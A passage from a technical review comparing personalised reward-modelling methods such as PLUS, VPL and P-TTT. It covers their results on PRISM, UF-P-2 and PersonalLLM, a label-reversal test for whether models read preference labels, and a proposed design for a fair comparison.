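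Nam and colleagues also tested PLUS on PRISM, with three past examples per user. The table shows accuracy on held-out conversations from users in the training data, and accuracy for 308 unseen users.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| BTL | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 60.1% | 60.6% |
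| Summary, untrained summariser | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| User's own ratings of what matters | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS did best on seen users, but its lead over distributional preference learning, which can't personalise, was only 1.1 points. On unseen users, every personalised method did worse than BTL. The trained summariser also did worse on them than the untrained one, which suggests that it had adapted to the people in the training data. Nam and colleagues blame the small size of PRISM relative to the variety of its users. Each participant had also rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factuality, but even those ratings didn't help to predict an unseen user's choices (last row).

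The summaries helped a larger model more. When Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of unseen users, adding a PLUS summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1, however, scored 74.4% with or without the summary. Switching to a model that was better at judging responses in general therefore raised accuracy more than any form of personalisation did here, and left less for personalisation to add.

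They also report that GPT-4o's responses with the summary won 72% of comparisons with its default ones. The reward model from the last row of the table judged these comparisons. It predicts only 62% of unseen users' actual choices, so the win rate is weak evidence that those users would have been happier with the responses that used the summary.

### Reversing the labels in the prompt

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues asked whether a reward model trained with past pairs in its prompt pays attention to which responses the user chose. They swapped the words "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the past pairs and left all the responses unchanged. They used only reversals that settle the answer, meaning that every simulated user who fits the new labels would choose the other response in the test pair. They then counted how many correct predictions switched. A model that ignores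 the labels would never switch, and one that reads them perfectly always would. (Kim and Kim's swap test does the same for VPL's encoder.)

On average, 86% of the correct predictions stayed the same in tests on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, with Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For the Qwen model on UF-P-2, only 7% of predictions switched, which fits its 53.3% accuracy on new pairs.

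The past pairs did affect the models' predictions. On the UF-P-2 training data, the Qwen model's accuracy was 48% without the pairs and 97% with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on shortcuts, such as recognising earlier questions.

The design of the data makes such a shortcut easy. Each training example comes with four past pairs drawn from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million combinations, but UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training examples. Almost every example therefore has a unique combination of pairs, and the model can memorise the answer that goes with each one without reading the labels. It then reaches high accuracy in training without learning to predict choices on new pairs. Poddar and colleagues guarded against the same problem in VPL by showing each target pair several times with different contexts. Wang and colleagues don't report trying this with prompts.

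They also told the model to pay attention to the labels, in both training and testing. On UF-P-2, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0%, and slightly more predictions switched. On UF-P-4, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.8%, and the share of predictions that switched fell from 21% to 8%. Their models were tiny by current standards, so a large language model might use the labels much better. The test takes little enough compute to run on any model.

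### Storing the choices in the model's weights

Wang and colleagues' own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), makes a small part of the reward model different for each user. In a transformer, each layer contains a small network that ends by multiplying a list of activations, k, by a matrix W. P-TTT adapts this matrix in every sixth layer. For each past pair, it takes the activations at the last token of the chosen response, k⁺, and of the rejected one, k⁻, and makes the update

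W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The step size η is 0.5. The vector v comes from the weights that turn the model's final output into a reward, so it represents a direction associated with high reward. The formula needs no backpropagation and only one pass through the past pairs. The system can then remove those pairs from the prompt and score new responses with the adapted matrices.

In the simplest case, a single adapted layer whose output feeds straight into the reward, the updates change a new response's reward in proportion to

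Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k.

The reward rises if the response resembles those the user chose and falls if it resembles those the user rejected. Suppose there is one past pair, with k⁺ = (1, 0) for the chosen response and k⁻ = (0, 1) for the rejected one. The reward for a new response A with activations (0.8, 0.1) rises by 0.7, and the reward for a response B with (0.2, 0.6) falls by 0.4, so A gains 1.1 relative to B. If the label were reversed, B would gain 1.1 relative to A.

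Wang and colleagues prove that reversing all the labels always reverses the change in this way. The prediction switches only if the change is larger than the difference between the shared model's scores. If the shared model scored A higher by 0.5, the final gap would be 1.6 with the original label and −0.6 with the reversed one. If it scored A higher by 2, the prediction would be A with either label. In the experiments, 78% of correct predictions switched.

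The table gives accuracy on new pairs, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model second. Every method had four labels per user.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 49.9 / 49.9% | 58.4 / 58.5% | 48.8 / 50.0% |
| VPL | 50.2 / 50.2% | 57.7 / 58.6% | 50.1 / 50.0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 52.7 / 50.6% | 58.8 / 59.2% | 50.2 / 50.1% |
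| PLUS | 51.8 / 51.4% | 58.9 / 58.7% | 50.7 / 50.8% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9% | 60.5 / 60.1% | 51.1 / 56.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6 / 70.7% | 59.4 / 62.3% | 58.2 / 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5% | 64.0 / 64.6% | 61.3 / 62.5% |

P-TTT was the most accurate on all three datasets, and scoring took just over half as long as it did with the pairs in the prompt. Updating the matrix at every token instead of once per pair reduced accuracy on UF-P-2 from 75.4% to 59.5%. Replacing the update rule with one designed for predicting the next word reduced it to 50.1%.

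VPL's 50.2% on UF-P-2 is stronger evidence against VPL than its result in Kim and Kim's re-run, where the data probably included many pairs on which the users agreed. The UF-P-2 training and test sets contain 8,348 examples, or 4,174 for each of the two users, which is close to the roughly 4,000 pairs left by the 2024 filter. BTL also scores 50%, as it did in 2024. So Wang and colleagues seem to have run the original VPL code on nearly the same data that gave 74.8% in 2024, and VPL learned nothing about the user.

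The comparison gave the method four labels instead of eight, and its example counts rule out repeating each target with new contexts. Either change might explain the failure. The size of the language model can't explain it, since the 2024 result used the even smaller GPT-2.

The table also suggests that a vector can hold enough detail about a user. P-TTT updates each matrix by v multiplied by a single vector, the sum of the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so it too compresses a user into one vector per adapted layer. Meta reward modelling needs only a few weights per user and still reached 70% on UF-P-2. Both methods use a fixed formula for how a label changes the reward, whereas VPL's encoder has to learn this from scratch.

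However, P-TTT may benefit from the fixed pool of 100 questions. If the model interpreted each label correctly 77% of the time (the accuracy BTL reached in 2024 when it trained on one simulated user), a majority vote over four labels would identify the user's type 87% of the time. Accuracy on new pairs would then be about 70% rather than 75%. A model that had memorised what each answer in the pool implies could do better. It would also pass the label-reversal test, because reversing one user's answers on UF-P-2 gives exactly the other user's answers. Only testing with new context questions can rule this out. PersonalLLM's test set did include 20 unseen users, but the reported accuracy combines them with seen ones.

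Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels. P-TTT adds the same amount for every label that points the same way, so twenty such labels have five times the effect of four. But in a BTL fit, each label has less effect as the model learns to predict it. With many labels, P-TTT might therefore override what the shared model has learned about good responses.

In its own paper, PLUS scored 69.4% on UF-P-2, 11 points above BTL. Here, with a reward model of the same size, it scored less than 2 points above BTL. The datasets and training details differ, but LoRe's large gain over BTL on PRISM also disappeared when other groups tested it. A method's lead in its own paper, including P-TTT's, is therefore weak evidence until another group reproduces it.

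### Profiles without preference labels

A description of a user can also come from their history, without pairwise choices. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this on 2,830 questions from real people, each with the person's earlier questions and a list of points that the answer should cover for that person. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers the points and one that avoids them. The first counts as "preferred", although the users never chose between the two.

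Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on any of the three topics, at 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. The models had no information about the user in this test, although the benchmark presents these scores as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. The models still scored above 50% because many of the points are things almost anyone would want. With the true list in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99%, as expected, because it wrote the responses from that list.

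Reward models were less accurate with up to ten relevant items from the user's history in the prompt than with no history. When a separate trained model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from this answer, accuracy recovered and often passed its original level. In the PLUS results, too, a summariser trained for the task did much better than raw examples. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may make better use of a raw history.

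*Personalized RewardBench* also tests an adapted VPL that receives a written profile instead of labelled pairs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL scored 56% to 57% and BTL scored 68% to 69%. With an 8-billion-parameter model the order reversed, with VPL at 63% to 71% and BTL at 60% to 62%. Little of this lead came from the profile, because without one VPL was already about 10 points ahead of BTL on lifestyle questions and 6 points ahead on society and culture. The differences between VPL and BTL reflect how well each network happened to train more than they reflect personalisation.

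*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares VPL with a much simpler model that uses no preference labels. A language model writes 64 explanations of why a product or business might suit a user, and a small network with 2.8 million parameters picks one. The network's inputs are the language model's internal representations of the request, the user's profile and each explanation. It learns to predict each explanation's ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the wording matches, in the same order, what the user wrote.

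VPL also needed labelled pairs, so Ma and colleagues created them from the same score, treating the candidate with more overlap as the user's choice. The small network and VPL performed almost equally. The explanations they picked had average scores of 0.264 and 0.263 respectively on Amazon data, 0.191 and 0.192 on Yelp, and 0.169 and 0.170 on Google. SynthesizeMe did about as well as picking at random.

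The tie does not show that preference labels are unnecessary, because nobody chose between these explanations and overlap in wording is a crude measure of taste. Ma and colleagues also gave each user another user's fitted parameters or past examples, and the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008, so none of the methods was making much use of information about the individual. Ma and colleagues explain that most of the personalisation had already happened, because the language model had the user's profile when it wrote the candidates.

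### Designing a fair comparison

None of these studies can show whether VPL uses a few labels better than prompting does. A fair test would compare at least VPL, past pairs in the prompt, a trained summariser and a method that fits weights directly, under the following conditions.

1. **The same model and labels.** Every method should start from the same language model, train on the same users' pairs and have the same number of tuning runs. A prompt-based model should get the same fine-tuning as VPL.
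2. **A BTL baseline trained on those same pairs.** It should use the labels of every training user but have no information about who gave them. The prompt-based methods also need a version with the user's examples removed, to separate what they learn about the user from what they learn about good responses.
3. **Unseen users and unseen context questions.** Training should also combine each target pair with several different context sets, for every method and not only VPL.
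4. **Label reversal and user swaps.** Every method should take both tests, preferably on pairs that divide real users.
5. **Two to twenty labels.** Accuracy at 2, 4, 8, 12 and 20 labels would show where each method does best. The same users should appear at every point, with larger context sets that contain the smaller ones, so that the curve doesn't also reflect a change in who is being tested.

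The test set also has to be large enough to detect a difference between methods. If two methods disagree on 20% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.6 points with 300 pairs and 0.8 points with 3,000. Judging by their margins of error, the filtered Chatbot Arena test set has roughly 300 pairs and the PRISM test set roughly 3,000. Chatbot Arena could therefore reveal only differences of more than about 5 points, while PRISM could reveal a difference of 2 points. The true standard errors are somewhat larger because choices by the same user are correlated.

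Neither the filtered PRISM data nor the filtered Chatbot Arena data can supply the full curve. That would take thirty questions per user, ideally on separate topics, with twenty labels for the context set and ten for testing. The median user has 14 distinct questions in PRISM and 6 in Chatbot Arena after filtering. A developer could run the whole test now on PersonalLLM's simulated users, but a test on real people would need new data.
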